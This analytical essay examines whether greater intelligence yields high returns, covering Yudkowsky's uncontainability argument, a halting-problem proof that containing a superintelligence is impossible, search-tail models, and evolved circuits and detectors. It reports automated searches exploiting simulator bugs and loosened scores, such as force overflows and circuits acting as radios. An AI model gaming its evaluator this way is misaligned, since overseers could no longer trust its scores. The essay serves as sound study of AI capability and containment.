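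Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that the short version of Popper's argument is true only by definition. A professor might tell his class that they won't know some of the answers in an exam, because nobody can know the answers to questions they don't know the answers to. This doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions. Similarly, Popper's remark doesn't show that there are discoveries still to come. The article bets that there are, but its reason is that there have been many surprises in the past.

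The article also mentions a milder reply, that we can sometimes foresee a discovery in outline. Some people predicted television at the start of the twentieth century, for example. This is a fair point against Popper, but it hardly helps anyone who wants to list an agent's options, because those people didn't know how to make a television.

Popper's argument applies to any growing body of knowledge, whether or not a superior mind is involved. We can't list what the world's chemists will discover in the next ten years, but we don't infer from this that chemists are about to become immensely powerful. Similarly, our inability to list an AI's future ideas is weak evidence that it is much more capable than we are. For greater intelligence to give the AI an advantage, it must reach valuable ideas sooner than we would, or reach some that we never would.

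Popper's claim and the Deep Blue argument also cover different cases. Popper's claim is about predictors trying to foresee their own results, and it allows that someone better informed could foresee them. A physics teacher, for example, often knows what her pupils will find in next week's experiment. The Deep Blue argument is about a less capable predictor trying to foresee what a more capable agent will do, as when a pupil tries to predict the teacher.

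### A theorem about another kind of containment

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; a version appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2021) claims to prove that containing a superintelligence is impossible in principle. The paper uses "contain" in a different sense from Yudkowsky, who means holding an agent's possible strategies in our minds. It defines a machine as containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict that it will harm humans, and lets it act otherwise.

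The proof starts from the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed in the 1930s that no algorithm can answer this correctly for every program and input. An algorithm that could always tell whether a program will harm humans would solve the halting problem. For any program T and input I, one can write a new program that first runs T on I in isolation and then does something harmful. The new program causes harm if and only if T stops on I, so checking it for harm would reveal whether T stops. The harm-detecting algorithm therefore can't exist.

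This shows that no single procedure gives the right answer for every program, but it doesn't show that any particular program is beyond our understanding. As *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) notes, an algorithm may still solve the halting problem for some inputs. For example, we know that a program that only prints the number five will halt.

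The busy beaver, an example used by Alfonseca and colleagues, illustrates this point. A busy beaver is a simple program that writes the most symbols before stopping of any program its size. In 2016, the best program found with five working states stopped after 47,176,870 steps, and researchers believed, but could not prove, that about forty others would run forever. In 2024, an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled all the remaining cases and confirmed that the program already found was the best, but no algorithm can identify busy beavers of every size.

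The theorem also has very little to do with intelligence. The program in the proof can be stupid, since it only runs another program and then causes harm. The impossibility also holds for every checking algorithm, however clever. Vingean unpredictability, however, depends on the predictor's intelligence, because a predictor as capable as Deep Blue could predict Deep Blue.

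## From unforeseen options to high returns

A smarter agent's options can surprise us and still be worth very little. Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, repeats a remark that the economist George Akerlof reportedly made at a seminar on how many new ideas people could form by combining old ones. Akerlof accepted that the number was huge, but asked, "aren't most of them like chicken ice cream!" Chicken ice cream is an unforeseen option, since few people listing desserts would think of it, but a chef gains nothing by thinking of it.

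To infer high returns to intelligence from unforeseen options, we need to know how good the best of those options are and whether a better mind can find them without trying everything.

### The best of N draws

A simple model makes the question about value precise. An agent examines N strategies, whose values are independent random draws from some distribution, and carries out the best one. More thinking increases N, and how much the agent gains from this depends on the distribution's upper tail, which holds the rare strategies of very high value.

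The best of N draws usually lies near the value z that about one draw in N exceeds, so N × P(draw > z) ≈ 1. We can solve this for z once we know how quickly the distribution's tail thins out.

- If values spread evenly between 0 and 1, then P(draw > z) = 1 − z, and z ≈ 1 − 1/N.
- A normal tail falls roughly like e^(−z²/2), which gives z ≈ √(2 ln N).
- An exponential distribution with mean 1 has P(draw > z) = e^(−z), so z ≈ ln N.
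- In a Pareto distribution, the kind that fits large fortunes and city sizes, a few cases dwarf the rest. With exponent 2 and a minimum value of 1, P(draw > z) = 1/z², so z ≈ √N.

The table gives the average best result for a thousand draws and for a million. The last column shows how many draws the agent needs to double the thousand-draw average.

| Values of the strategies | Best of 1,000 | Best of 1,000,000 | Grows roughly like | Draws needed to double the best of 1,000 |
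|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even spread from 0 to 1 | 0.999 | 0.999999 | 1 − 1/N | Impossible |
| Normal (standard deviations above the mean) | 3.2 | 4.9 | √(2 ln N) | About 13 billion |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 7.5 | 14.4 | ln N | About 1.8 million |
| Pareto, exponent 2 | 56 | 1,770 | √N | 4,000 |

With a cap on values, an agent that has looked at a thousand strategies has almost nothing left to gain. In the normal case, returns diminish steeply. Going from a thousand draws to a million adds 1.6 standard deviations, and going from a million to a billion adds only 1.2. In the exponential case, each thousandfold increase in search adds the same 6.9 units, and in the Pareto case it multiplies the result by about 32. (Rare lucky searches pull the Pareto averages up. Half of all thousand-draw searches find nothing better than 38.)

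However, the agent makes new discoveries equally often in all four cases. If it searches twice as far, it has an even chance of beating its old best, because the best of 2N independent draws is as likely to be in the second half as in the first. Jones proves that, for any continuous distribution, the chance that the next draw after N sets a record is about one in N. So a smarter agent could keep finding options that beat ours in a domain where none of them is much better than ours, which would make premise 2 true there and premise 3 false.

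Our ignorance of the tail does give Yudkowsky some support. Suppose we think there is a 90% chance that a domain is exponential and a 10% chance that it is Pareto. The expected result of a million draws is then about 190, although the most likely result is near 14. We can't rule out high returns in this domain, and their expected value is high, but they are still probably modest.

The tail also depends on the units of value. Suppose the logarithm of a strategy's value follows a standard normal distribution. Going from a thousand draws to a million makes the logarithm of the typical best strategy's value about one and a half times as large, but raises the value itself from about 24 times the median to about 125 times. An agent that wants as many diamonds as possible therefore has higher returns than one that cares about the logarithm of its diamonds, even if both find the same mines.

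### Combining components

Economists use the best-of-N model to study technological progress. Kortum's *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (1997) models researchers as sampling new production techniques, with productivity depending on the best ones found so far. Breakthroughs become harder to find as the best techniques improve. Kortum uses this to explain why patenting stayed roughly constant over forty years while research employment rose sharply.

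In Kortum's model, productivity grows steadily if the distribution of techniques has a Pareto tail. If the exponent is 2 and the total number of draws grows by 4 per cent a year, productivity grows by 2 per cent a year. With an exponential tail, the same growth in draws adds only a constant amount to productivity each year, so the percentage growth rate falls towards zero. Lasting growth in this model seems to require that very good techniques exist far out in the tail.

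Jones shows that thinner tails can be enough if inventions are combinations of components. An inventor can include or leave out each of k components, which gives 2^k combinations. Ten components give 1,024 combinations and twenty give 1,048,576. If the combinations' values are exponentially distributed, the best is worth about k × ln 2, so each new component adds about 0.69 units. If the values are normally distributed, the best value grows roughly with the square root of k. Steady growth is still possible in that case, because when the number of components grows by 4 per cent a year, the best value grows by about 2 per cent.

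With a thin-tailed distribution such as the Gompertz, which demographers use to model life expectancy, the value of the best of 2^k combinations grows only like the logarithm of k. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of value is normal, has a tail thick enough to make that growth speed up without limit as k increases.

Jones also compares the two models with the history of US patents. If breakthroughs are large, as in Kortum's model, a constant number each year is enough for steady growth. US inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985, which matches this model. With thin tails, each breakthrough is small, so steady growth needs more of them every year. By 2019, the annual total had reached 390,000, including patents to foreign inventors. A separate count of "breakthrough" patents, which differ from earlier patents and resemble later ones, rose more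 than twentyfold over the twentieth century. These figures fit thin tails better, although changes in patent law make them hard to compare over time. If Jones is right, an agent that searches a little further than humanity will find technologies only slightly better than ours.

The supply of good combinations can also shrink. Clancy (2018), in *Combinations of technology in US patents, 1926–2009*, finds that US patents have made fewer novel connections between technologies since the 1950s. In models that treat inventions as combinations of technologies, inventors use up the pool of ideas unless new connections replenish it.

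### Judging the combinations

Combination makes options easy to generate, but someone still has to find out which ones are good. *Recombinant Growth* (Weitzman, 1998) concludes that growth is ultimately limited more by our ability to process potential new ideas into usable form than by our ability to generate them.

The essay *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* gives an example in which a hundred ideas form 4,950 pairs. If 1 per cent of the pairs are viable, we gain 49 new ideas, which can pair with each other and with the old ones. After a few rounds, there are 153 million untested pairs. At a million dollars a test, the whole US economy of 2020 could have paid for only 21 million tests a year. From then on, progress depends on the testing budget, and extra ideas make no difference.

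Faster thinking doesn't help much if the agent has to evaluate every combination. A machine that checked a million combinations a second could get through all the combinations of 44 components in a year. One a thousand times faster could manage 54. With 266 components, there are about as many combinations as atoms in the observable universe.

Jones replies that people can quickly discard bad combinations such as chicken ice cream. Chess grandmasters often find the best move after examining only a tiny fraction of the possible lines, and the mathematician Henri Poincaré wrote that useless combinations never even occur to an inventor. This may be right, but an inventor who skips bad combinations without evaluating them is no longer just testing combinations, and must know something about where the good ones are.

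The agent also has to evaluate options accurately. *Whether or Where?* (2026) studies when considering more candidates starts to make the choice worse, for searches that pick the highest-scoring candidate using a score that is an imperfect guide to true value. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) shows how this can happen when answers are either right or wrong. The search succeeds only if the highest-scoring right answer beats the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose one answer in a hundred is right, so a thousand draws contain about ten right answers and 990 wrong ones. If a wrong answer occasionally gets a greatly inflated score, a larger search is more likely to include one that beats all the right answers.

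This weakens Yudkowsky's argument that a rational agent will pass over terrible unknown options and take the good ones, because the agent can do so only if it can tell them apart. An agent that gets better at generating options but no better at judging them may end up worse off.

### No free lunch

The best-of-N model leaves out an important part of intelligence, because it describes an agent that searches more, which isn't quite the same as one that thinks better. In the model, the strategies' values are independent, so knowing some of them gives no hint about the others, and a genius who evaluates a thousand strategies does no better than a fool who evaluates a thousand.

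The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s, generalise this point. Every search method performs equally well when averaged over all possible problems. Suppose each of three strategies either works or fails, so there are eight possible worlds. If all eight are equally likely and the first two strategies have worked, the third works in one of the two remaining worlds and fails in the other, so the agent's successes are no evidence about whether the third will work. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) discusses a similar case with eight equally likely situations, in which every learning algorithm has an expected error of one half. The theorems ignore repeat visits to options already tried, which Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, describes as a way to remove a feature of search that people usually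 don't care about.

People are much better than mice at solving a great many problems in the actual world, so one mind can be much better than another in general. The no-free-lunch theorems don't contradict this, because they average over worlds in which nothing resembles anything else, and ours isn't like that.

Igel and Toussaint state in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that when all the problems in a set are equally likely, search methods perform equally well on average if and only if the set is "closed under permutation". This means that if we take any problem in the set and shuffle which option has which value, we get another problem in the set. Sets of real problems are unlikely to meet this condition. For example, a cake baked at 180 degrees will be much like one baked at 181. Shuffling the results among the temperatures could give us a problem where the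 cake burns at 181 degrees and stays raw at 182, which doesn't happen in real ovens.

So a better mind helps only where the domain has regularities for it to use. The definition of a rich domain doesn't include this requirement. Consider a password of twenty random letters. There are about 2 × 10^28 possibilities, and a machine making a trillion guesses a second would take over 600 million years to try them all. Nothing in the rules proves that nobody will guess it tomorrow. The domain therefore meets both conditions of richness, but a genius is no more likely to guess the password than anyone else who guesses at the same speed. (Stealing it is another matter.)

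Nim has the opposite problem. It is so regular that a player who knows the winning calculation has nothing more to gain from intelligence. The argument from rich domains requires a domain that is too irregular for us to solve but regular enough that a better mind can do better in it. Chess meets both conditions, since programs play it far better than any human without examining every line of play. Yudkowsky's claim that almost everything interacts with everything else supports only the first condition. If anything, it counts against the second, because there are no patterns to learn when interactions are too tangled.

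### Better draws instead of more draws

In the model, an agent that understands a domain's regularities draws strategies from a better distribution, which can help much more than extra draws. If strategy quality is normally distributed, raising the mean by 1.6 standard deviations improves the expected best draw as much as going from a thousand draws to a million.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, tested both approaches on AI agents. They gave the same language model twelve long tasks, such as proving mathematical statements in a form a computer can check and writing fast code for graphics chips. A program scored every attempt. On each task, they compared ten teams of ten agents, whose members could share discoveries on a forum, with about a hundred agents working alone.

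Adding more agents working alone soon brought diminishing returns. On every task, the best of 20 agents achieved between 60 and 94 per cent of the improvement that the best of about 100 achieved over a single agent. On nine of the twelve tasks, normal distributions fitted to the scores predicted a higher score for the best of 100 than any lone agent reached, so the real upper tails were even thinner than those of a normal distribution.

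But some of those limits came from the agents. On one of the coding tasks, scores clustered just below 12, and the best of a hundred lone agents reached 11.8. The average team then scored 13.1 and the best team 16.5, so the apparent limit of about 12 did not come from the task. Teams used the same model for the same time, and the researchers attribute the extra gain to what the agents shared. When many similar searchers, including people, stall at the same level, we learn more about the searchers than about the domain. We would need to measure how far human results fall below the real optimum.

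The experiment doesn't show that better searching always wins. On two tasks, the best of a hundred lone agents beat the best of ten teams. Single teams of a hundred scored worse than single teams of 64 on all four tasks where the researchers tried both.

### Yudkowsky's case for sustained returns

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* is mostly about the related question of whether an AI's self-improvement would sustain itself. Yudkowsky contrasts the "fizzle", in which gains are only logarithmic, with two more optimistic cases.

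Yudkowsky calls the first "intelligence combustion". The world economy has grown roughly exponentially for many decades as people have reinvested what they gained from their discoveries, and growth has neither collapsed nor exploded. On this view, thinking machines would gradually join the economy and speed it up. He roughly attributes the view to the economist Robin Hanson, who has predicted that the world economy's doubling time would fall to between a month and a year.

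Yudkowsky's case for an "intelligence explosion" starts from human evolution. If gains in intelligence were logarithmic, each equal step would take about ten times as much optimisation as the one before. Roughly two million years separate the first *Australopithecus*, an early ape-like relative of humans, from *Homo erectus*. The step from *Homo erectus* to us should then have taken about twenty million years, but it took less than two million. Yudkowsky calls this version "incredibly oversimplified" but says a more careful analysis reaches roughly the same conclusion.

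Yudkowsky then points out that people have never been able to reinvest their gains in their own brains. Agriculture, science and computers made us much more productive, but none of them gave us faster neurons or larger brains. An AI could use its gains to get itself more hardware and better algorithms, so he expects its growth to be much steeper than ours.

The evolutionary argument is decent evidence against a logarithmic law that applies everywhere. Evolution, a fairly blind process, kept finding better brains without taking ever longer, and those brains continued to increase fitness on balance. But this evidence stops at humans, and the question is about returns beyond the human level. There is also a selection effect, since a lineage whose returns ran out early would not have produced anyone able to study the question. Yudkowsky's report has a section on this bias.

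Critics can use evolution to argue against him. Intelligence was so useful to our ancestors that selection should have increased it until the drawbacks of any further increase outweighed the benefits, and perhaps it had reached that point. However, many of those drawbacks were biological. A larger brain needs more food and has to fit through the birth canal, and a computer has neither problem. Evolution may have stopped because of these drawbacks, well before better thinking stopped being useful.

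The reinvestment argument also depends on the tail of the distribution. An AI that uses its gains to acquire a thousand times more hardware gets a thousand times more draws. This would greatly improve its results if they follow a Pareto distribution, but only by another standard deviation or two if they follow a normal one. For Yudkowsky's argument to work, the extra intelligence must also improve the draws themselves, as sharing discoveries improved the teams' scores.

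### Fixed data

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, challenges the idea of an intelligence explosion. He starts with a model from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which intelligence I grows at a rate dI/dt = O/R, where O is the effort going into improving the system and R is its "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, the two cancel and growth is only linear.

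Benthall then asks how recalcitrant prediction is, since it matters for most goals. He treats it as Bayesian inference, which updates prior probabilities on data, and considers four ways a predictor might improve. It can calculate more accurately, but only until its calculations are exact. It can calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware. It can't intelligently improve its prior, because the prior is by definition whatever it believed before it saw any data. Finally, it can use better data, but it has to get that from the world. He concludes that self-improvement through better algorithms alone soon reaches a limit.

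He is clearly right about some questions. Suppose all we know about a bent coin is the result of a hundred tosses. Our estimate of its chance of landing heads will typically be off by about five percentage points. No amount of thought can reduce this error, and to halve it we would need about four hundred tosses in total.

But we may be far below the limits that Benthall identifies, and our calculations far from perfect. Astronomers discovered Neptune, for example, by reasoning from observations that others already had. The prior is also less fixed in practice than in his model. Real thinkers have never considered most of the hypotheses that fit their data, and much of science consists of thinking of new ones. A smarter agent can also choose which data to collect, and some problems, such as proving a theorem, need no new data. Benthall says that his argument isn't decisive.

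### Fishing out the pond

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond. The first fish are easy to catch because they live in the shallows and take any bait. The rest are warier and live deeper, so each catch takes longer. In the 1950s, drug companies won approval for over forty new drugs per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, but by the 2000s the figure was less than one. Thorstad argues that artificial researchers would face the same decline, because fishing-out is "a feature of problems, not agents".

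He is right that discoveries get rarer in the best-of-N model, since the chance that the next draw sets a record falls as one over N, whatever the shape of the distribution's tail. But returns can still be high, because in a Pareto domain the records also get larger. This is how Kortum gets steady growth from increasingly rare breakthroughs.

In Thorstad's own example, computer chips, the productivity of research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Yet the industry kept up Moore's law, the doubling of hardware capacity about every two years, which over 43 years comes to a factor of about three million. It did so by spending vastly more on labour and capital, so this isn't a pure return to intelligence, but it does show that a field can still make enormous progress after its easy ideas have been used up.

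His phrase about problems and agents also seems too strong. How hard an idea is to find depends on the method as well as the idea. A new method can make a whole class of hard ideas easy, as the telescope did for astronomy. But agents will eventually exhaust the easy discoveries each new method allows, so new methods would have to keep coming.

Thorstad adds that the slowest part of a process limits how fast the whole can go. If we speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm's work without limit and can't speed up the rest, the whole algorithm runs at most ten times faster. This is a serious obstacle to an AI multiplying its own speed many times over. But Thorstad is arguing against sustained growth by many orders of magnitude. He allows that diminishing productivity may not be a severe threat to research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond what we know. The argument from rich domains doesn't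 require many orders of magnitude of growth, since a modest jump in intelligence could be enough to find something valuable that we missed.

### When better prediction buys less

Even if an agent can keep improving its predictions, each improvement may be worth less than the last. Suppose an insurer sells a million-dollar policy for $100,000. If it can be 90 per cent certain that a customer won't claim, it expects to break even. At 99 per cent, it expects to make $90,000 per policy. At 99.9 per cent, it expects to make only $9,000 more, and at 99.99 per cent only another $900. Each tenfold cut in errors adds a tenth as much profit as the one before.

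In this example, the insurer can never make more than the price of the policy. Returns to accuracy are very different for a planner whose plan fails if any step goes wrong. If it predicts each step correctly 90 per cent of the time, it can plan one step ahead with a 90 per cent chance of success. At 99 per cent it can plan about ten steps ahead with the same chance, at 99.9 per cent about a hundred, and at 99.99 per cent about a thousand. Each tenfold cut in the error rate lets it plan about ten times as far ahead, provided that early errors don't make later ones worse, as they do in chaotic systems.

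## Physical effects discovered by automated search

Since the 1990s, researchers have used automated search to design circuits, robots and scientific instruments. Some of the designs depend on physical effects that the researchers had not accounted for. Most early searches used evolutionary algorithms, which start with random designs, score each one, copy the best with small random changes, and repeat. These algorithms have no understanding of physics, so their successes are better evidence of what a domain contains than of what intelligence adds.

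### Thompson's circuit

The best-known case is an experiment by Adrian Thompson at the University of Sussex in the mid-1990s. He used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip made of small logic cells. Bits in memory set what each cell does and which neighbours it connects to, so changing the bits changes the circuit.

In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Thompson (1997) set the task of telling a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. The circuit had to output a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other, without the clock or external timing components that would have made this trivial. It had to fit in a corner of the chip with 100 cells, each of which reacts in under five nanoseconds. One cycle of the slower tone lasts at least 200,000 times as long. Many people thought the task was impossible.

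The corner had 1,800 configuration bits, which allow about 10^542 circuits. The program began with 50 random ones. It loaded each onto the real chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone, and scored the circuit by the difference between its average output voltages for the two tones. It kept the best circuit and bred 49 new ones. The best of the first 50 produced 5 volts whatever the input. After 220 generations, the best circuit basically copied its input to its output. By generation 4,100, the last faults were gone. The full run of 5,000 generations took two to three weeks and about 250,000 trials.

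The search tried only 250,000 of 10^542 possible circuits, too few to succeed by luck alone. It worked because the score rewarded very small improvements. In earlier experiments, Thompson had scored only whether the output voltage was above or below the threshold between logical 0 and 1, and those runs failed. Without a graded score, small improvements went unrewarded, and the search was closer to random guessing.

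Thompson then fixed the outputs of as many cells as he could without harming the circuit's performance. Only 32 cells mattered, and a few of those had no connection through which they could affect the output. Fixing one of them still severely degraded the circuit's performance. Thompson suggested that these cells influenced their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling.

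Thompson and Paul Layzell later worked out part of the explanation. The unconnected cells lie next to the paths of some time-critical signals and seem to adjust those signals' delays. The main timing mechanism, which measures how long the input stays high, was harder to explain. Within about 20 nanoseconds of the input going high, all detectable activity stopped. It resumed only when the input fell, and 200 nanoseconds later the output was correct. Something must have stored the length of the pulse. Thompson and Layzell guessed that a stray capacitance was slowly charging or discharging, but they couldn't confirm it. Neither a simulation nor a copy built from separate chips reproduced the behavior.

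Nobody understood the circuit before it worked, and even its maker understood it only partly afterwards. An expert who saw the 1,800 bits in advance would have had no reason to prefer them to any others. This is very close to strong cognitive uncontainability. But the search program had no model of why the circuit worked either, so we can be in this position without facing any intelligence.

The case is strong evidence that a small piece of silicon is a rich domain. It is much weaker evidence for high returns to intelligence, and in one respect it is evidence against them. The simulation's failure suggests that a brilliant designer without access to the chip might never have found the circuit, because the relevant facts were missing from everyone's model. The program ran 250,000 experiments on the physical chip. Such a designer with the same access might have needed far fewer, but Thompson's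 experiment doesn't show how many.

We also don't know how much better the circuit was than a human design. Thompson thought it reasonable to claim that it used significantly less silicon than a human designer would need, though he admitted that "genius designers" might prove him wrong. He also explained that people don't build such circuits because they would have to solve equations for the interactions of every piece of metal and silicon at once. Engineers instead divide a circuit into parts and restrict how the parts affect each other. This rules out a huge number of possible circuits but lets engineers understand the ones they build.

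### How fragile it was

Thompson's measurements show that his circuit was less fragile than its reputation suggests. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) says that it worked only in the specific temperature conditions of the lab, but it worked perfectly over the ten-degree range it had been exposed to during the search. When Thompson heated the chip to 43 °C with a light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows, the output for one of the tones was wrong for a small fraction of the time. When he moved the circuit to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 per cent, and another hundred generations restored perfect performance.

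A circuit that relies on the exact delays in one chip may fail in another, because chips of the same model are not quite identical. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, loaded the same hand-designed oscillator onto four modern FPGAs of one model and measured frequencies from 9.37 to 9.91 MHz. Thompson proposed scoring every circuit on about ten chips at different temperatures, so that only robust designs would survive.

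Fragility greatly reduces a design's value to a manufacturer, who needs thousands of copies to work. It matters less to an attacker, who often needs a trick to work only once on a particular machine.

For years, few people could repeat the experiment because the manufacturer, Xilinx, had discontinued the chip and makers of newer chips kept their configuration formats secret. After hobbyists and researchers reverse-engineered one of the formats, *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) reported replicating the tone experiment on a modern chip. Thompson's success therefore did not depend on his particular equipment.

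### The evolved radio

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes a search that produced a radio by accident. Layzell wanted a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. Engineers normally set the frequency with a capacitor, but he gave the search only ten transistors and a board of programmable switches to connect them.

Random networks of transistors almost never oscillate, so at first the search had nothing to improve. Layzell therefore also rewarded any circuit with a strong output signal, even if the signal was only noise. Ten of the twenty runs then produced real oscillators within 1 per cent of the target frequency.

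Some other circuits got high scores, but on an oscilloscope their signals were weak and their frequencies fluctuated rapidly. They were amplifying radio waves from computers elsewhere in the laboratory rather than oscillating themselves. The waves were steady enough over each two-millisecond measurement to earn the circuits a good score. The tracks on the printed circuit board served as an aerial, connected to an open switch whose very high resistance let the circuit respond to faint signals. When someone brought a hand near one of these circuits, its output voltage rose.

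Nobody had designed the board to receive radio waves or given the program any information about them. This is good evidence against Roli and colleagues' view that algorithms can't find affordances nobody built in. But the radio was useless as a 25 kHz oscillator. It scored well only because Layzell had loosened the scoring to get the search started.

Replacing the transistors in the successful oscillators with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30 per cent. Some oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. In an earlier experiment, circuits had used the oscilloscope that measured them as part of their wiring and failed when Layzell unplugged it.

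Bird and Layzell knew of only one earlier device that had acquired a new sense in a similar way. In 1958 the cyberneticist Gordon Pask put electrodes in a dish of iron sulphate solution, where currents made fine metal threads grow between them. He rewarded useful behavior with more current, which let the threads grow further. In about half a day he trained a dish to distinguish a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz one. According to Bird and Layzell, a device can acquire a new sense this way only if it is physical and its parts have no fixed role and respond to many kinds of influence. They argue that a simulation contains only the interactions its programmer put there.

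### Exploiting errors in simulators

Programmers also put interactions into simulations by mistake. Lehman and colleagues collected 32 stories about evolutionary algorithms that surprised the people running them, and many involve programming errors. In a simulation by the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims, creatures swam at impossible speeds by quickly twitching small body parts. The simulator calculated motion in simple steps, and the errors from fast movements added up and gave the creatures free energy. Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier and got nearly perfect scores almost at once. The software applied forces so large that the number overflowed and the simulator recorded zero force. When physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon, the program put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists corrected their model, but the next results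 broke another physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

These results support the premise that we fail to foresee what a search will find. Foresight should have been easy here because the programmers had written every rule themselves, yet they still couldn't list what the rules allowed. The results are not evidence about undiscovered physics, and they would be useless in the real world, where the aircraft would have been torn apart.

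Other stories in the collection involve real physics. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved controllers for small two-wheeled robots that had to drive towards a light. They expected the textbook solution, in which each light sensor controls the opposite wheel and the robot steers gently towards the light. Many of their robots spun towards it in loops instead. This looked inefficient, but the spinning robots coped better with high speeds and with hardware differences between robots, and they got stuck in corners less often. Blind search had found a strategy with several practical advantages over the standard design, and the researchers understood the reasons for them only after watching and analysing the robots.

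We can't use the collection to estimate how often this happens. Lehman and colleagues asked for stories on mailing lists, received 90 and published what they call a "greatest hits" selection. Nobody sent in the thousands of runs that produced expected results. But surprises are also underreported, because researchers usually treat them as bugs, fix them and leave them out of their papers. The stories show that such finds exist, but a claim about almost all domains would need a sample that wasn't selected for surprises.

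### Wireless chips

Later searches have produced designs that people want. Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton University, with colleagues in India, uses machine learning to design chips for high-frequency wireless signals. *Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers* explains that engineers usually start from a known template and adjust its dimensions. There is "no reason to believe" that this approach is optimal, according to the abstract of a talk by Sengupta on the website of IEEE SSCS, a professional society for circuit engineers. His group starts from the required behavior instead. A neural network quickly predicts how any pattern of metal will affect a signal, and a search program looks for a pattern with the required effect.

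The resulting patterns look random. In The Engineer's *AI confounds humans with improved chip designs*, Sengupta says that "humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better". The group manufactured a handful of the designs, and they worked. The method cuts design time from weeks of skilled work to hours, according to Electronics Online's *Researchers leverage AI for wireless chip design*. The improvement in the chips is harder to quantify, though Sengupta describes some of the performance as previously unachievable. The method also produces faulty designs that people have to catch, as Electronics For You's *AI driven design of advanced wireless chips* reports.

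Thompson and the Princeton engineers lacked different kinds of understanding. The laws that govern the Princeton chips are well known, and a computer can use them to calculate what a given pattern will do. The engineers can therefore recognise a good design before anyone makes it, so the designs aren't strongly uncontainable, even though they were unforeseen. But even after testing, the engineers can't give a simple account of why one shape works and another doesn't.

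### Gravitational-wave detectors

Gravitational waves are tiny distortions of space caused by events such as black hole collisions. The American observatory LIGO detects them by sending laser light along two perpendicular arms, each four kilometres long, and comparing the light that comes back. In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2023), Krenn, Drori and Adhikari searched for better arrangements of the lasers, mirrors and other parts. The paper's final version appeared in *Physical Review X* in April 2025.

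Ten optical elements can be arranged in over 100 million layouts, each with its own settings. To avoid checking them one by one, Krenn and colleagues built a simulated grid of mirrors and beam splitters with up to several hundred adjustable numbers. Making a mirror fully transparent has the same effect as removing it, so a program can move from one layout to another by gradually changing the numbers. Their program ran a thousand such searches in parallel, changing the numbers at each step in the direction that improved the simulated detector, and used about 1.5 million processor-hours. Progress came in jumps separated by long periods of little improvement.

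The researchers compared the search's designs with Voyager, a planned successor to LIGO's current detectors, after a computer had optimised more than fifty of Voyager's settings for each target. A design that beats the optimised Voyager must therefore have a better layout as well as better settings. The search found fifty such designs. The table shows the largest improvement in sensitivity for each target.

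| Target | Frequency range | Gain over optimised Voyager | Gain over original Voyager |
|---|---|---|---|
| General use | 20–5,000 Hz | 4.2 times | 6.8 times |
| Mergers of very early black holes | 10–30 Hz | 2.2 times | 9.5 times |
| Supernovae | 200–1,000 Hz | 4.0 times | 5.0 times |
| Aftermath of neutron-star mergers | 800–3,000 Hz | 5.3 times | 9.0 times |

These are the best figures within each range, and the averages are lower. For supernovae, the average gain in sensitivity over the optimised Voyager is only 1.6 times. But a detector that is twice as sensitive reaches twice as far in every direction, so it covers eight times the volume. The average gain of 4.1 times for neutron-star mergers could therefore mean almost 69 times as many detections. The returns look much higher when measured by detections than by sensitivity.

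The researchers worked out how several of the designs function after the simulator had scored them but before anyone had built one. The supernova design contains a pair of ten-gram mirrors, which weigh so little that the pressure of light noticeably moves them. This amplifies the signal about a thousandfold while adding little noise. Physicists already knew the principle, called an optical spring, but had applied it only to the standard layout. The simulator contains only known physics, so we should expect the search to find new uses for known principles, as it did here.

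If the simulator checked a design at too few frequencies, the program exploited the error by producing detectors that were extremely sensitive at exactly those frequencies and at no others. Krenn and colleagues fixed this by checking a hundred frequencies. Thermal noise, the random jitter of the mirrors' coatings, was a more serious problem. The gains in the table leave it out, and the simplified designs with short cavities had far too much of it. Lengthening the shortest light paths from ten centimetres to five metres helped, but the general-purpose design still needs better coatings to reach its full sensitivity. Some of the fifty designs still beat Voyager when thermal noise is included. *AI designs 50 gravitational wave detectors that could outperform human-made ones* notes that a few could become upgrades to existing observatories if tests succeed.

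Several groups have since developed the method. *Co-design of ground-based gravitational wave detector networks* (2026) adds reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to handle choices that can't be varied gradually, such as materials. *ADAPT for Science* (2026) uses a team of AI agents for the search, but its sensitivity formula counts only quantum and laser noise, so its designs could have the same problem with heat. Klimesch's *Computational Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2026) describes AI search as having different biases from those of human experts. If that is the main reason for its success, the new designs came from searching in different places, which doesn't require greater intelligence.

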